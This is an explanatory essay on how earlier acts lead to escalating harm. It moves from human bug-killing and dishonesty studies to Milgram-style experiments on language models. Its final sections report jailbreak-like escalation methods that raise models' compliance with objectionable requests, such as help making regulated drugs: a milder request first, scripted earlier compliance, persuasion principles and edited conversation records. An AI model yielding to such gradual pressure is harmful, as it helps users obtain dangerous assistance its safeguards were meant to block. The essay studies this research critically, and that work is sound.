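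During a first task, which the experimenter presented as practice, some participants had to kill more bugs than others. Everyone then had a fixed time to put more bugs into the grinder at their own pace. The researchers wanted to know whether people who had killed more in practice would also kill more when they could choose how many to kill.

The effect appeared, but in the first two studies only among people who said they felt some similarity to bugs. Martens and colleagues had expected something like this, because killing a creature you feel some kinship with should be more disturbing and leave you with more to justify. The result is still weaker evidence than a plain difference between two groups, since researchers who look at enough subgroups will often find one that fits their prediction.

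The design tests self-justification more directly than Milgram's shock series. The experimenter randomly assigned how much harm each person did at first, so those who killed more during practice were not simply more callous. The later task was the same for everybody, and nobody ordered them to do more than before, whereas Milgram's teachers had to raise the voltage after every mistake. If earlier harm still led to more harm, something about having done the earlier harm must be the cause.

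People who kill more bugs at first might kill more later because practice makes them quicker. Martens, Spee Kosloff and Lydia Eckstein Jackson tested this explanation in a 2010 study, summarized in Lewis (2010), *Crossing the Line*. Participants first put either one bug or five into the grinder. Some believed they were killing the bugs, and others knew they weren't. Starting with five bugs led to more killing later only among people who believed the killing was real. Practice can't explain this, since the people who knew the machine was harmless had handled just as many bugs.

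The study also bears on desensitisation, the possibility that people mind killing less after doing it several times. Of the two groups that started with five bugs, one knew the killing was fake and so had no reluctance to overcome. Desensitisation alone might have led the group that believed the killing was real to kill as many bugs as this group, but it gave them no reason to kill more. They did kill more, so something besides a loss of reluctance seems to have driven them.

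Self-justification is not the only possible explanation for the later killing. People who believed they were killing bugs may have found it exciting, or wanted to get a nasty job finished. According to The Psychologist, Martens and Kosloff suggested in 2012 that both justification of earlier acts and desensitisation were probably at work, and listed arousal and feelings of power as other candidates. A Macmillan textbook is more definite. Its caption to a picture of the grinder, titled *Does Killing Beget Killing?*, says that those who first killed five bugs "justified their aggression by killing even more later". The experiment measured how many bugs they killed, and their motive is an inference.

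*Evidence that Killing Escalates Within‐Subjects in a Bug‐Killing Paradigm* (Martens and Kosloff, 2012) looked for the same escalation in individuals over time. The 2010 study is more informative because it compared randomly formed groups, and a rise within one person is easier to confuse with warming up. Other laboratories have used the grinder to study different questions, but the finding that early killing leads to more killing seems to come mainly from Martens and his co-authors. An independent replication with a large sample would be more useful than another variation on the design.

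Two doctoral theses at the University of Alberta studied justification in other ways. Webber (2014) varied how human the insects seemed. People killed more insects and felt less guilty when the descriptions made the insects seem less human, and how far they could justify the killing as moral mediated the effect. This shows that being able to justify an act makes people do more of it. But the justification came from how the researcher described the insects, not from a need to defend earlier killings.

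In *Does it Bug You?*, Blatter (2017) used self-affirmation, a technique in which people reflect on something they value about themselves. If killing threatens a person's belief that he is good, a reminder of his good qualities should make the killing less distressing. But Blatter cites research in which self-affirmation backfired because people reflected on something related to the threat. Thinking about one's kindness to animals, for instance, might make killing a bug feel worse. So an experiment like this could find no reduction in distress even if a threatened self-image does cause the escalation.

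These experiments also bear on whether people who act under orders feel responsible. Dissonance theory depends on their feeling responsible, because someone who can blame the experimenter has little to justify. Götz, Mitschke and Eder (2023), in *Conflict experience and resolution underlying obedience to authority*, told 45 people to destroy some coffee beans, then a paper crane, and finally seven live beetles, one after another. Half received only instructions. The rest received almost the same instructions, but when they objected, the experimenter stressed that the decision was theirs.

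| | Ordered to continue | Reminded that they could choose |
|---|---|---|
| Killed the beetles | 22 of 23 | 7 of 22 |
| Received no prod | 19 of 23 | 5 of 22 |

Most people did not want to kill the beetles, and the way the experimenter answered their objections had a very large effect. In a second experiment, people who complied reported more agency and more responsibility after supposedly killing bugs than after destroying other things. Milgram's theory of the agentic state implies that they should have reported less. The experimenter had told anyone who hesitated that he himself was responsible, but this apparently did not relieve them of feeling responsible.

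Milgram's own participants gave similar answers. According to the 2025 article on teaching, he asked them to divide responsibility for the learner's suffering among themselves, the experimenter and the learner. Obedient participants gave the experimenter only slightly more than they gave themselves. They answered after the session, when, according to the article, they had time to blame themselves. But together the two results weaken the objection that orders left Milgram's teachers with nothing to justify.

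Killing bugs differs greatly from shocking a person, so the comparison may overstate or understate the effect of earlier harm. It may overstate the effect because killing can't be undone, whereas a shocked learner can still recover and accept an apology. These studies support the claim that past harm commits people to further harm. But the bugs are all alike, so the fifth killing is no worse than the first, and the studies don't test whether the effect is stronger when harm increases in small steps.

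### Getting used to it, or not noticing

Habituation means that people respond less to something after repeated exposure to it. A teacher who winces at the learner's first groan may feel much less at the eighth, without having formed any opinion about the shocks he has given. Or he may not notice how far things have gone, because he compares each shock only with the one before. Under either explanation, small steps would make him more likely to continue. The table compares these explanations with self-justification. Its entries are inferred from the general ideas, since each has several versions.

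| | Self-justification | Habituation | Failure to notice change |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the earlier steps alter | His opinion of what he has done | How strongly he feels about it | What he compares the next act with |
| Same effect if he only watched the earlier steps | No | Largely | Yes |
| Can push him further than someone who never minded | Yes | No | No |
| His reaction when he sees the whole series at once | He defends it | He knows it is wrong but feels little | He objects |

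The 2010 insect study addressed the third row, and its result favours self-justification. Researchers who study dishonesty have produced most of the evidence on the other rows.

Francesca Gino and Max Bazerman (2009) studied when people notice someone else's misconduct. Participants acted as auditors, looking at jars of coins and deciding whether to approve another person's estimate of the contents. The estimator earned more by exaggerating. For some auditors the exaggeration grew gradually over many rounds, while for others it jumped to the inflated level at once. Across four studies, auditors were more likely to approve inflated estimates that had risen gradually, at least partly because they had failed to notice the change.

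This fits the second row of the table, because the auditors were judging another person's lies. But it isn't completely free of self-justification. If an auditor has approved nine slightly inflated estimates, rejecting the tenth might mean admitting he should have rejected the ninth. A stricter test would have people watch the estimates rise gradually without approving any of them, and decide only at the end.

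Harvard revoked Gino's tenure in 2025 after an investigation concluded that she had committed research misconduct in four papers. She denies the misconduct. None of the findings concern the 2009 paper or its data. Still, it would be unwise to rely on the paper's result until independent researchers have replicated it.

Failure to notice the escalation is a poor explanation of what Milgram's teachers did. They announced the voltage before each shock and pressed switches in a labelled row, and in the later versions they heard the learner scream. Many argued with the experimenter about the shocks. Kaposi and Sumeghy found that obedient participants often skipped the announcement, which makes the explanation slightly more plausible, but someone who avoids saying "300 volts" probably knows the voltage.

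Neil Garrett and colleagues (2016) provided the best-known evidence for habituation. Eighty people advised an unseen partner about the amount of money in a jar. Their lies grew over rounds in which they could earn more by misleading the partner, but not when lying would benefit only the partner. Some participants did the task in a brain scanner. Their amygdala, a region involved in emotion, responded less to dishonesty as the lies went on, and a bigger drop in this response from one decision to the next predicted a bigger increase in the following lie.

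Garrett and colleagues concluded that people get used to their own dishonesty and so lie more. The drop in brain response came before the increase in lying, which supports this conclusion. But the amygdala responds to many things, including novelty and money, so a weaker signal need not mean less guilt. The drop would also be compatible with self-justification, because people who have persuaded themselves that a lie is fine should feel less bad about the next one.

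No group began with a large lie, so the study doesn't show that the gradual start mattered. It does show escalation without any orders, whereas in Milgram's free-choice condition most teachers stayed near the bottom of the scale. The obvious difference is that a bigger lie earned the participant more money, while a stronger shock earned the teacher nothing. Habituation might remove a reason not to do something, but people also need a reason to do it, which the experimenter's orders supplied in the standard shock procedure.

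Evidence from people under orders gives less support to habituation. In Götz and colleagues' first experiment, participants who had just killed seven beetles reported more arousal and less pleasure than after grinding coffee. Milgram's teachers sweated and trembled near the top of the scale, after giving twenty or more shocks, so any habituation was too slow to offset the rising voltage. Some may still have occurred, since a man who started at 400 volts might have trembled even more, but nobody has made that comparison.

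Two sets of experiments directly compared gradual with sudden temptation and had opposite results. David Welsh and colleagues (2015) had people solve problems over several rounds and report their own scores, which allowed them to cheat. For one group, the payment for each reported success rose from round to round. Another group had no comparable temptation until the last round, when both groups faced the same one. More people cheated in that round if the payment had risen gradually.

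Welsh and colleagues attribute this to moral disengagement, telling oneself that a wrong act is acceptable because, for example, everybody does it or nobody gets hurt. Participants who had faced the rising payments disengaged more, and those who disengaged more were more likely to cheat. Moral disengagement is close to self-justification, and asking people about their reasoning improves on inferring it from what they did. People also cheated less after prompts that made them think about caution and duty.

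The statistical link between disengagement and cheating doesn't prove that one caused the other, because people who have cheated also look for excuses afterwards. Another explanation is that people who had cheated in earlier rounds had learned by the last round that nobody checked, while the other group had to take that risk for the first time. Milgram's teachers may similarly have learned that the experimenter would stay calm. Guilt would not be needed to explain the behavior in either case.

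In four experiments, Nils Köbis and colleagues (2017) found instead that severe bribery was more likely when the opportunity came suddenly than when it came gradually. Participants played a game in which they competed for a contract and could bribe the official who awarded it. Some could offer a severe bribe immediately, while others reached that point through a minor one. The researchers kept the payoffs the same, and differences in how people judged the acts did not explain the result.

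The two results may differ because Welsh's experiments increased the reward for the same offence, while the bribery game kept the reward the same and made the offence worse. Milgram's procedure is more like the bribery game, since the teachers had their $4.50 from the start and only the harm grew. The Köbis result therefore counts against the small-steps explanation more than the Welsh result supports it.

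The bribery result also suggests that self-justification can work against escalation. A person who pays one large bribe can excuse it as a single lapse, but someone who has already paid a small one would have to excuse a pattern, and may prefer to stop while the offence is still minor. Dissonance theory allows for both outcomes, because people can relieve the discomfort either by stopping or by making excuses. The theory doesn't specify which they will choose, which is a weakness if it is meant to predict escalation.

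Stopping was harder for Milgram's teachers than for players in the bribery game. A player could stop at the small bribe and carry on playing without having to explain himself to anyone. A teacher who wanted to stop at 75 volts had to defy a scientist sitting a few feet away.

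## The shock experiment repeated with language models, 2022 to 2026

A human teacher who reaches 300 volts remembers giving 285, and an experimenter can't erase that memory or give it to someone who never pressed the switch. He can do both with a language model, a program that calculates which words are likely to come next in a text. In a conversation, that text includes the model's earlier replies, which are usually its only record of what it has done. If the experimenter deletes a reply or inserts a false one, the model usually has no other record that would reveal the change.

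Researchers have run versions of Milgram's experiment on language models since 2022, and in 2026 one team edited the record of a model's earlier obedience. The team's results show that such a record can lead to more obedience. They are weaker evidence about self-justification, because a model can continue a pattern in a text without having anything to justify.

### Simulated participants

Aher, Arriaga and Kalai (2023) simulated 100 participants with a version of GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, in *Using Large Language Models to Simulate Multiple Humans*, which first circulated in 2022. A program wrote the record of a session in the third person, following Milgram's 1963 procedure, and stopped whenever it was the participant's turn. The model then wrote what "Mr. Lopez" or "Ms. Wagner" did. In a second query, the model classified that sentence as a shock or a refusal so that the program could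 choose the experimenter's reply.

Of the 100 simulated participants, 75 went to the end, compared with 26 of Milgram's 40. Of the 25 who stopped early, 23 stopped after the 300-volt level, where the learner pounds on the wall. Milgram's participants also began to refuse there, so the simulation reproduced the pattern of when people stopped as well as the approximate share who went to the end.

The model may have been repeating its training data, since many textbooks describe Milgram's experiment. In one sample session, the program states that the learner makes no audible noise, but the model then describes "the learner's screams of pain". The screams didn't come from the session's text. They fit the better-known version of the experiment, in which the learner protests aloud, but they could also come from any story about torture.

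Aher and colleagues therefore wrote a new scenario. The participant monitors a sleepy driver and presses a button to submerge her briefly in water whenever she drives dangerously. After twenty submersions she pulls over and honks her horn, and after two more she goes silent. Again, 25 of the 100 simulated participants stopped early.

The new scenario also replaced the series of increasingly strong shocks with submersions that were all the same. Aher and colleagues did not present it as a test of small steps, but the identical result suggests that the simulated obedience didn't depend on rising harm. This tells us little about people, because the model was only generating a plausible account of what they might do. The scenarios also differed in nearly every other detail, which could have hidden an effect of the steps.

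### Eleven models and twelve buttons

In *Open-source LLMs administer maximum electric shocks in a Milgram-like obedience experiment*, Pihlakas and Dagohoy (2026) put the model in the participant's place, whereas in the GPT-3 simulation the model wrote about a participant. They tested 11 open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, through a commercial service with its content filter switched off.

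The model plays Alice, the teacher. A simple program plays both the experimenter and the learner, Bob, using fixed phrases. The experimenter reads out two words, and Bob repeats them in the right or wrong order at random. After each mistake, the experimenter asks Alice to press the next of twelve numbered buttons. Her reply must begin with PRESSED or REFUSE, and she may add a comment.

Bob's reactions get worse in pairs:

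| Button | Bob's reaction |
|---|---|
| 1–2 | Says the shock was barely perceptible |
| 3–4 | Flinches mildly |
| 5–6 | "Ouch" |
| 7–8 | Says it was very painful |
| 9–10 | Asks to stop and says he can't take it any more |
| 11 | No response, to the shock or to the next words |
| 12 | The run ends |

If Alice refuses, the experimenter uses one of five prods, the last of which is the same as Milgram's fourth. Milgram's prods started again each time a teacher balked, but these five cover the whole run, so the sixth refusal ends it even if the earlier five were at different buttons. This makes it easier for a model to quit than it was for Milgram's teachers.

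Pihlakas and Dagohoy varied three things:

- They either kept the model's comments in the record or deleted them, leaving only the words PRESSED and REFUSE.
- In half of the conditions, they replaced the fifth prod with a threat to shut the model down.
- In half of the conditions, the program answered for the model at every odd-numbered button, writing PRESSED into the record as though the model had said it.

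Combining these gives eight conditions. Each model did 30 runs in each, for a total of 2,640.

### How many runs reached the last button

The standard condition, which is closest to Milgram's, keeps the comments and has no threat or inserted presses. The table compares it with two conditions that each differ from it in one way. Models are ordered by how often they reached the last button in the standard condition.

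| Model (30 runs per condition) | Reached button 12, standard condition | With inserted presses | With comments deleted | Average highest button, standard condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LFM2-24B | 28 | 30 | 29 | 11.9 |
| gpt-oss-20B | 20 | 25 | 20 | 10.8 |
| Gemma-3n | 15 | 27 | 30 | 10.4 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 1 | 9 | 7 | 9.0 |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0 | 7 | 1 | 8.2 |
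| DeepSeek-V3 | 0 | 3 | 18 | 7.4 |
| Mistral-Small-24B | 0 | 0 | 0 | 5.3 |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 5.2 |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 0 | 0 | 0 | 4.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3.5 |
| All 11 models | 65 of 330 | 101 of 330 | 105 of 330 | 7.0 |

In Pihlakas and Dagohoy's standard condition, the typical run ended at around the seventh button, where Bob first says that a shock was very painful. Only 65 of the 330 runs in that condition reached the end, and 63 of those came from three models. Across all eight conditions, 800 of 2,640 runs (30 per cent) reached the end. The abstract's statement that most models "reached or approached the final shock level before refusing" is true of each model's most obedient run, but it is misleading about the typical run in the standard condition.

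The three obedient models are fairly small, but size doesn't explain the result, because Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B are also small and never reached the last button in the standard condition. An average over the 11 models depends on which models were in the sample, so it is about as informative as Milgram's pooled rate.

The three models also reached the end in different ways. The number of prods implies that Gemma-3n pressed every button without a prod in 15 runs and refused until the experimenter gave up in the other 15. LFM2-24B looks more like Milgram's hesitant teachers. It usually objected, on average at about the ninth button, but gave in after an average of about two prods in the runs it completed.

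The result for gpt-oss-20B is hard to interpret because about 40 per cent of its replies in the standard condition broke the format rule, and the program discarded these and asked again. Pihlakas and Dagohoy think that most of them were refusals, though they haven't checked this systematically. If they are right, the model often refused and the program ignored it until it complied. The experimenter on Milgram's tapes also sometimes brushed aside a teacher's attempt to stop, but the teacher remembered making it, whereas the model's record doesn't include the discarded replies.

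The shutdown threat made little difference. It could hardly have made much, because a model met it only after refusing five times.

| Condition | Reached button 12, no threat | Reached button 12, with threat |
|---|---|---|
| Comments kept, no inserted presses | 65 of 330 | 61 of 330 |
| Comments kept, inserted presses | 101 of 330 | 103 of 330 |
| Comments deleted, no inserted presses | 105 of 330 | 110 of 330 |
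| Comments deleted, inserted presses | 123 of 330 | 132 of 330 |

Pihlakas and Dagohoy suggest that MiniMax-M2.5 is especially resistant to shutdown threats. In the standard condition, this is based on a single run that reached the last button. The model completed that run without a prod, so it would not have received the threat anyway.

The second column of figures is more useful as a near-repeat of the first. Pihlakas and Dagohoy did no significance tests, but the inserted presses and the deleted comments each raised obedience by about as much the second time as the first, so chance probably doesn't explain the increases in these 11 models.

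Some refusals came at an obvious breakpoint, just after Bob asks to stop. His request comes right before the model is told to press button 10. When the comments were deleted and the threat was in place, Qwen2.5-7B never refused before that button, and its first refusal came at 10.08 on average. Milgram's participants were also most likely to refuse when the learner first asked to be let out.

### Presses the model never made

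Inserting a press gives the model a past action it didn't choose, something no experimenter could do with Milgram's teachers. With inserted presses, the number of runs reaching the last button rose from 65 to 101, and the average highest button rose from 7.0 to 7.9, counting only the buttons the model pressed itself.

This result fits Milgram's argument that earlier obedience produces more obedience, but the inserted presses could also have raised obedience by removing half of the model's chances to refuse. A model that ignored the earlier presses and tossed a coin each time the experimenter asked it to press would reach the end before its sixth refusal in about 7 per cent of runs if it had to press all twelve buttons itself. If it had to press only six, it would do so in 50 per cent.

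Gemma-3n's results allow a better estimate than assuming that models choose at random, as if by coin toss. Gemma-3n never gave in to a prod, so it completed a run only if it didn't refuse at any button. With twelve decisions, it completed half of its runs. With six, it completed 27 out of 30, whereas it should have completed about 21 (71 per cent) if it was equally likely to refuse at each button.

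The models also probably lost the less important chances to refuse. Bob's reactions change after each odd-numbered button, so a model that answers only at the even-numbered buttons still decides immediately after his first complaint of severe pain, his first request to stop and his first silence. The inserted presses therefore probably made the models more obedient, but by less than the totals suggest.

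An inserted press has no comment attached, however, so this condition also removed about half of the model's own commentary. In runs where Pihlakas and Dagohoy deleted all the comments, inserting presses raised the total only from 105 to 123, and from 110 to 132 with the threat, about half the increase they found with the comments kept. Missing comments may therefore explain part of the apparent effect of inserted obedience. But Gemma-3n and LFM2-24B were already close to 30 out of 30 without comments, so they had little room to increase.

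The inserted presses caused part of the increase, but this doesn't show that the models were justifying themselves. A self-justifying model would press more often to defend the inserted presses, which it would take for its own, but a model that merely continues patterns would also press more often after reading PRESSED several times. Pihlakas and Dagohoy could separate these explanations by changing only a name in the text, attributing the odd-numbered presses to another assistant so that the model takes over a series someone else began. Staw made the same comparison with his business students.

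### Why deleting comments matters

The runs with deleted comments are better evidence about the mechanism. Deleting the comments raised the number of completed runs from 65 to 105 and the average highest button from 7.0 to 8.1. Most of the extra completed runs came from two models, DeepSeek-V3 and Gemma-3n, but the average highest button rose for seven of the 11 models and fell only slightly for the other four. DeepSeek-V3 reached the last button in 18 of 30 runs when it could not read its earlier comments, and in none when it could.

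A person who justifies giving a shock needs some belief that makes it acceptable, such as that the experiment is important or that the learner isn't really hurt. If a language model did something similar, we would expect to find the justification in its comments. Deleting them should then have weakened the justification and made the model less likely to continue, but it made the model more likely to continue.

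The result better fits precedent in context, meaning that a record of earlier compliance in the text a language model reads makes further compliance more likely. After six requests, a record without comments is little more than six repetitions of a request followed by PRESSED, so the most obvious continuation is another PRESSED. Comments interrupt that pattern, and comments that express doubt also make a refusal a more natural continuation.

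Pihlakas and Dagohoy propose a mechanism of this kind. They describe it as "somewhat similar to cognitive dissonance", but working on raw text and overriding the meaning of the situation. The similarity is loose, because a model can follow precedent in its context without discomfort or a change of belief. The mechanism is closer to what Dolinski suggested about the eight questions in the street, that repeating a response makes it more available than the others.

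Precedent should also favour refusal, because one REFUSE in the record makes another more likely. In the standard condition, several models kept refusing after their first refusal, as MiniMax-M2.5 almost always did. But a model that refuses because Bob is in pain would also keep refusing while he remained in pain, so this pattern doesn't distinguish precedent from a consistent response to the harm.

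Precedent can't be the whole explanation, since four fifths of the runs in the standard condition ended before the last button. Most models stopped despite a series of earlier PRESSED entries. The comments may also have helped by reminding the models of Bob's condition, as a written note would, without setting a precedent.

A supporter of self-justification could reply that the comments contained objections rather than excuses. Pihlakas and Dagohoy found expressions of distress in the transcripts of models that kept pressing, though they haven't counted them. A model that reads its own statement that the shocks are cruel, followed by its own next press, is like someone whose acts conflict with his beliefs. Dissonance theory allows that it could remove the conflict by stopping. But then dissonance would be reducing obedience in this experiment, and something else would have to explain why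 the models continued.

Whatever the mechanism, the result matters for software that runs language models through long tasks. Such software often shortens the record to save space, and may keep the model's actions but drop its remarks. Pihlakas and Dagohoy recommend keeping the remarks so that earlier hesitation can still influence later decisions.

### The comparison with a sudden demand

Every run in the eight conditions climbed one button at a time, as in Milgram's own experiments, and none asked a model to press button 12 at the start. Without that comparison, the effect of the small steps is as unknown here as it was in 1963. Pihlakas and Dagohoy list vulnerability to gradual violations among their main findings, but they say in their discussion that it needs more experiments.

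They propose a further condition that hides the model's past presses from it. If gradual escalation causes the obedience, they expect the model to obey less when this record is hidden. The condition would test the influence of the record but not the size of the steps, because a model that reaches button 11 would still have answered eleven separate requests.

They also point out that more buttons could have either effect. A longer series might build up more momentum, or simply give a model that refuses at random more chances to do so. (They give Milgram's number of switches as 20, but he had 30.)

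A more complete test would ask the model to press button 12 under three conditions. In the first, the model would have pressed the earlier buttons itself. In the second, the text would attribute the same presses to a different assistant. In the third, nobody would have pressed anything, and the experimenter would ask for the strongest shock at once. The first two conditions should include the same information about Bob's pain, so that they differ only in who pressed the buttons. The number of sessions limited Dolinski and Grzyb, but a language model can do several hundred runs in an afternoon.

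### Ben-Zion's agents and their moral ratings

Ziv Ben-Zion, a brain researcher at the University of Haifa, reported a much higher rate of obedience in 2026. He described the study in a July interview with the Israeli newspaper Calcalist, titled *The AI agents knew it was immoral, and yet they did it*. The study does not appear to have been published as a paper yet. His team ran a digital version of the experiment 80 times with several models, including two versions of ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and the Chinese model Kimi. In 79 per cent of the runs, the model went to 450 volts.

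The interview gives no results for individual models, which matters because the results for the 11 open-weight models were uneven. If there were four models with 20 runs each, 79 per cent could mean that all four usually obeyed, or that three always obeyed and the fourth did so in only 3 runs. Kimi-K2.5 never reached the last button in its 240 runs for Pihlakas and Dagohoy, so either Ben-Zion's Kimi was one of the less obedient models or the procedure made a large difference.

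One certain difference in the procedure was that when a model refused on the grounds that it was an AI, the researchers told it to imagine that it was human. From then on, it was playing a human participant, much as GPT-3 did when it wrote about Mr. Lopez. A model in that role may press the switch because most people in Milgram's laboratory famously did. Ben-Zion correctly says that his team didn't tell the models what to decide, but the instruction led to another attempt after some refusals. Without a count of how often the researchers used it, nobody can tell how much of the 79 per cent it explains.

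Ben-Zion also asked the models to judge the morality of what they had done, and they rated 450 volts as worse than 300, and 300 as worse than 15. He concludes that they "understood that what they had done was morally wrong" but did it anyway. This resembles Milgram's finding that most of his obedient participants would not have accepted the shock they had just given. Neither the people nor the models seem to have justified their actions by persuading themselves that 450 volts was harmless.

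But a ranking is a weak test, because someone who has justified everything he did can still think that the last shock was worse than the first. A better test would compare the models that obeyed with copies of the same models that had read about the shocks but not given any. If the models that obeyed judged 450 volts more leniently than the copies did, their judgement would at least have shifted in the direction that self-justification predicts. The interview mentions no such comparison group.

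### Whether the models recognised the experiment

In all of these studies, the model may recognize the experiment. Milgram had a milder version of this problem, since some of his participants suspected that the shocks were fake. A language model's training data probably includes the fact that they were, along with the names of the people involved and the percentage who obeyed. The set-up is also easy to recognize, because few other situations involve a memory test, a row of shock buttons and an experimenter who insists that you have no other choice.

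Recognising the experiment could change the result in either direction:

| How the model treats the scene | Likely effect on obedience |
|---|---|
| As a staged experiment in which nobody is hurt | Higher, because there is no victim |
| As a story to continue in the familiar way | Higher, since most of Milgram's best-known participants obeyed |
| As a test of whether it will refuse | Lower, because the admired response is to stop |
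| As a real situation | The result the researchers wanted to measure |

Gemma-3n was completely obedient in half of its runs and completely defiant in the other half. It might help explain this split if a model could respond in different ways in different runs, although ordinary randomness early in a run could also produce it.

The models also had good reason to treat the scene as fiction, even if they didn't recognise it. Pihlakas and Dagohoy gave the model the part of Alice and began each run with lines they had written for her. To press a button, the model only had to write the word PRESSED. Writing that word as part of a story harms nobody and isn't an act of obedience. Ben-Zion didn't tell his models that the experiment was a simulation, but they may still have treated it as one.

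Pihlakas and Dagohoy's list of limitations doesn't include the possibility that the models recognised the experiment. They have published their transcripts, so a simple first check would be to search the models' comments for Milgram's name and compare the runs that mention it with the rest. This would miss models that were influenced by what they had read about the experiment but didn't mention him.

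Some ways of cleaning the data could hide the problem. *Assessing Social Alignment* (2024) adapted the GPT-3 set-up to test whether giving a model a personality changes the level at which it withdraws. It filtered out runs in which the text departed from the story. This keeps the records comparable, but it could also exclude runs in which the model remarks that this is the Milgram experiment or refuses to take part, and researchers should count those responses.

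Changing the story, as Aher and colleagues did with the sleepy driver, is a better solution, though they admit their scenario still resembles Milgram's. A setting less like his would help more. *Obedience to Unsafe Clinical Instructions* tested 20 models, some proprietary, on medical decisions in which someone gives an unsafe instruction. It applied six kinds of pressure taken from Milgram's work, including authority, threats and an offer to take responsibility. A model is less likely to recognise Milgram's experiment in a hospital discharge than in a shock generator, and the offer to take responsibility is close to what Milgram's experimenter told worried teachers. The design could show which pressures make models obey, but it has no rising series of demands, so it can't show whether they would obey more readily after taking a smaller step.

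Pihlakas and Dagohoy acknowledge that newer closed models may behave differently from the ones they tested. Companies usually add filters and further safety training to the closed models they sell. It is unclear from the *Calcalist* interview which versions of ChatGPT and Gemini Ben-Zion used. Among the 11 open-weight models, the proportion of completed runs in the standard condition ranged from 0 to 93 per cent, so the average is a poor predictor of how any model outside the sample would behave.

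## Gradual escalation in conversation and the loss of refusals in language models

A language model may refuse a request made outright but comply with it later in a conversation that began with milder requests. In multi-turn escalation, the requests become more objectionable in small steps, much as the shocks grew stronger in Milgram's graded series. Researchers can easily run the comparison Milgram left out by giving the same model the same final request thousands of times and changing only what comes before it.

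Two large experiments in 2026 tested how a single earlier exchange affects a model's response to the next request. In one, an easier request came first, and models complied much more often with the next one. In the other, a larger request came first, which made some models more likely to comply with the smaller one and others less likely. Neither experiment tested a long series of steps.

### How earlier text affects a refusal

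Developers train models to refuse certain requests, but the training makes a refusal likely rather than certain. Anything earlier in the conversation can change that likelihood, so a model can respond differently to the same request at the start of a conversation and after ten exchanges.

Most tests of refusals ignore gradual escalation. Jordan (2026), in *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models*, notes that the standard collections of harmful requests present each one with nothing before it. A model can do well on such a test and still comply with harmful requests during a conversation, and Jordan cites gradual escalation attacks that succeeded in most attempts.

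### An easier question first

In *Persuading Large Language Models to Comply with Objectionable Requests*, Meincke, Shapiro and colleagues (2026) tested whether principles that persuade people also work on models. The team included Robert Cialdini, who ran the door-in-the-face experiment with the zoo trip. They asked Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5, OpenAI's GPT-5 mini and Google's Gemini 3 Flash for help making regulated drugs. All three are reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer.

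For each of seven principles, the team wrote prompts that used the principle and control prompts of similar length and tone that did not. They ran 500 conversations for every combination of model, drug, principle and type of prompt, or 126,000 in all. Overall, the principles raised compliance from 35.3 to 51.3 per cent.

| Principle | Control | With the principle |
|---|---|---|
| Commitment (an easier request first) | 47% | 83% |
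| Unity (a shared identity) | 23% | 45% |
| Social proof (others do it) | 57% | 76% |
| Authority | 25% | 35% |
| Scarcity (time is short) | 54% | 63% |
| Liking (praise) | 19% | 26% |
| Reciprocity (a favour first) | 24% | 31% |

The commitment condition used the foot-in-the-door technique. The model first answered an easier question on a related subject, then received the real request with its full answer still in the conversation. In the control condition, the model received only the real request.

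Meincke and colleagues warn against reading the table as a ranking of the principles, because the results depend on how the prompts word each one. The control column supports this warning, since compliance without any persuasion ranged from 19 to 57 per cent even though every row used the same models and drugs. That 38-point gap is slightly larger than the effect of commitment, so neutral changes in wording can affect compliance as much as an earlier request.

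The comparison within the commitment row is still strong evidence that making an easier request first can weaken a refusal. The reason is less clear, because the easier question gave the model an example of its own compliance and also introduced the subject and related chemistry. A control conversation with the same chemistry but no compliance would help separate these possible causes.

It is also doubtful that the models committed themselves to anything. Jordan describes the earlier compliance as scripted, which suggests that the researchers supplied the answer. If so, the condition resembles the shock experiment in which a program inserted button presses into a model's record. Even if a model wrote the answer itself, a fairly innocent question would leave it with nothing to justify, as questions about soap would a housewife.

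The team chose drugs for which the models sometimes refused and sometimes complied, so the size of the effect applies only to borderline requests. A rise from 47 to 83 per cent multiplies the odds of compliance by about 5.5. If an easier question multiplied the odds by the same amount for a request that a model grants once in a thousand attempts, the rate would rise only to between five and six in a thousand. Further steps might multiply the odds again, which would make a long series much more effective than a single step, but this experiment tested only one step.

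Meincke and colleagues suggest that models learn the pattern from human writing, in which people usually follow through on what they have begun, and that training on human ratings then rewards cooperative answers. A model could therefore reproduce human consistency without the motives behind it. The explanation is plausible, but the experiment doesn't test it, because all three models presumably had both kinds of training.

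### A larger request first

Jordan tried the opposite order on nine models from the same three companies. The main experiment used 60 constructed questions, each of which asked for an opinion on which organisation of a certain kind was the worst in some respect, such as honesty or competence. The larger version of each question asked the model to rank every organisation of that kind, declare the ranking objectively correct and insult anyone who disagreed.

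Every conversation ended with the same small question. Some conversations contained only that question. In others, the model first answered a neutral factual question on the subject, refused a large request on a different subject, or refused the larger version of the same question. Jordan ran each question ten times in each condition, and two models from other companies judged every answer.

| Model | Asked directly | After answering a factual question | After an unrelated large request | After the larger version |
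|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 29.3% | 10.8% | 44.0% | 65.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 3.7% | 0.0% | 3.7% | 17.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6.5% | 0.3% | 16.3% | 32.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 20.3% | 4.7% | 13.5% | 37.0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 29.8% | 0.3% | 0.3% | 13.8% |
| GPT-5.6 sol | 58.8% | 41.0% | 35.3% | 43.3% |
| GPT-5 mini | 46.0% | 11.5% | 33.0% | 51.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 24.7% | 0.7% | 0.3% | 1.7% |
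| Gemini 3 Flash | 14.2% | 3.7% | 2.0% | 12.0% |

The figures for unrelated requests come from a separate comparison, in which the other rates differed by about two points at most.

Asking the larger version first had opposite effects on different models. Opus 5 then answered the small question 36.5 points more often, and three other Anthropic models also answered it more often. Gemini 3.1 Pro, which started from nearly the same level as Opus 5, answered it 23 points less often. GPT-5.6 sol and Haiku 4.5 also answered less often, while GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3 Flash showed no significant change. A test of only one model could therefore have suggested either that the human door-in-the-face effect carries over to language models or that it backfires.

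Opus 5 often granted part of the large request and refused it cleanly only 57.5 per cent of the time. After a clean refusal, it answered the small question 42.3 per cent of the time, compared with at least 97 per cent in the other conversations. Some of the increase therefore looks more like foot-in-the-door than door-in-the-face. But when Jordan compared only the conversations with a clean refusal against direct requests for the same questions, the increase was still between 27 and 34 points, depending on how the conversations were weighted.

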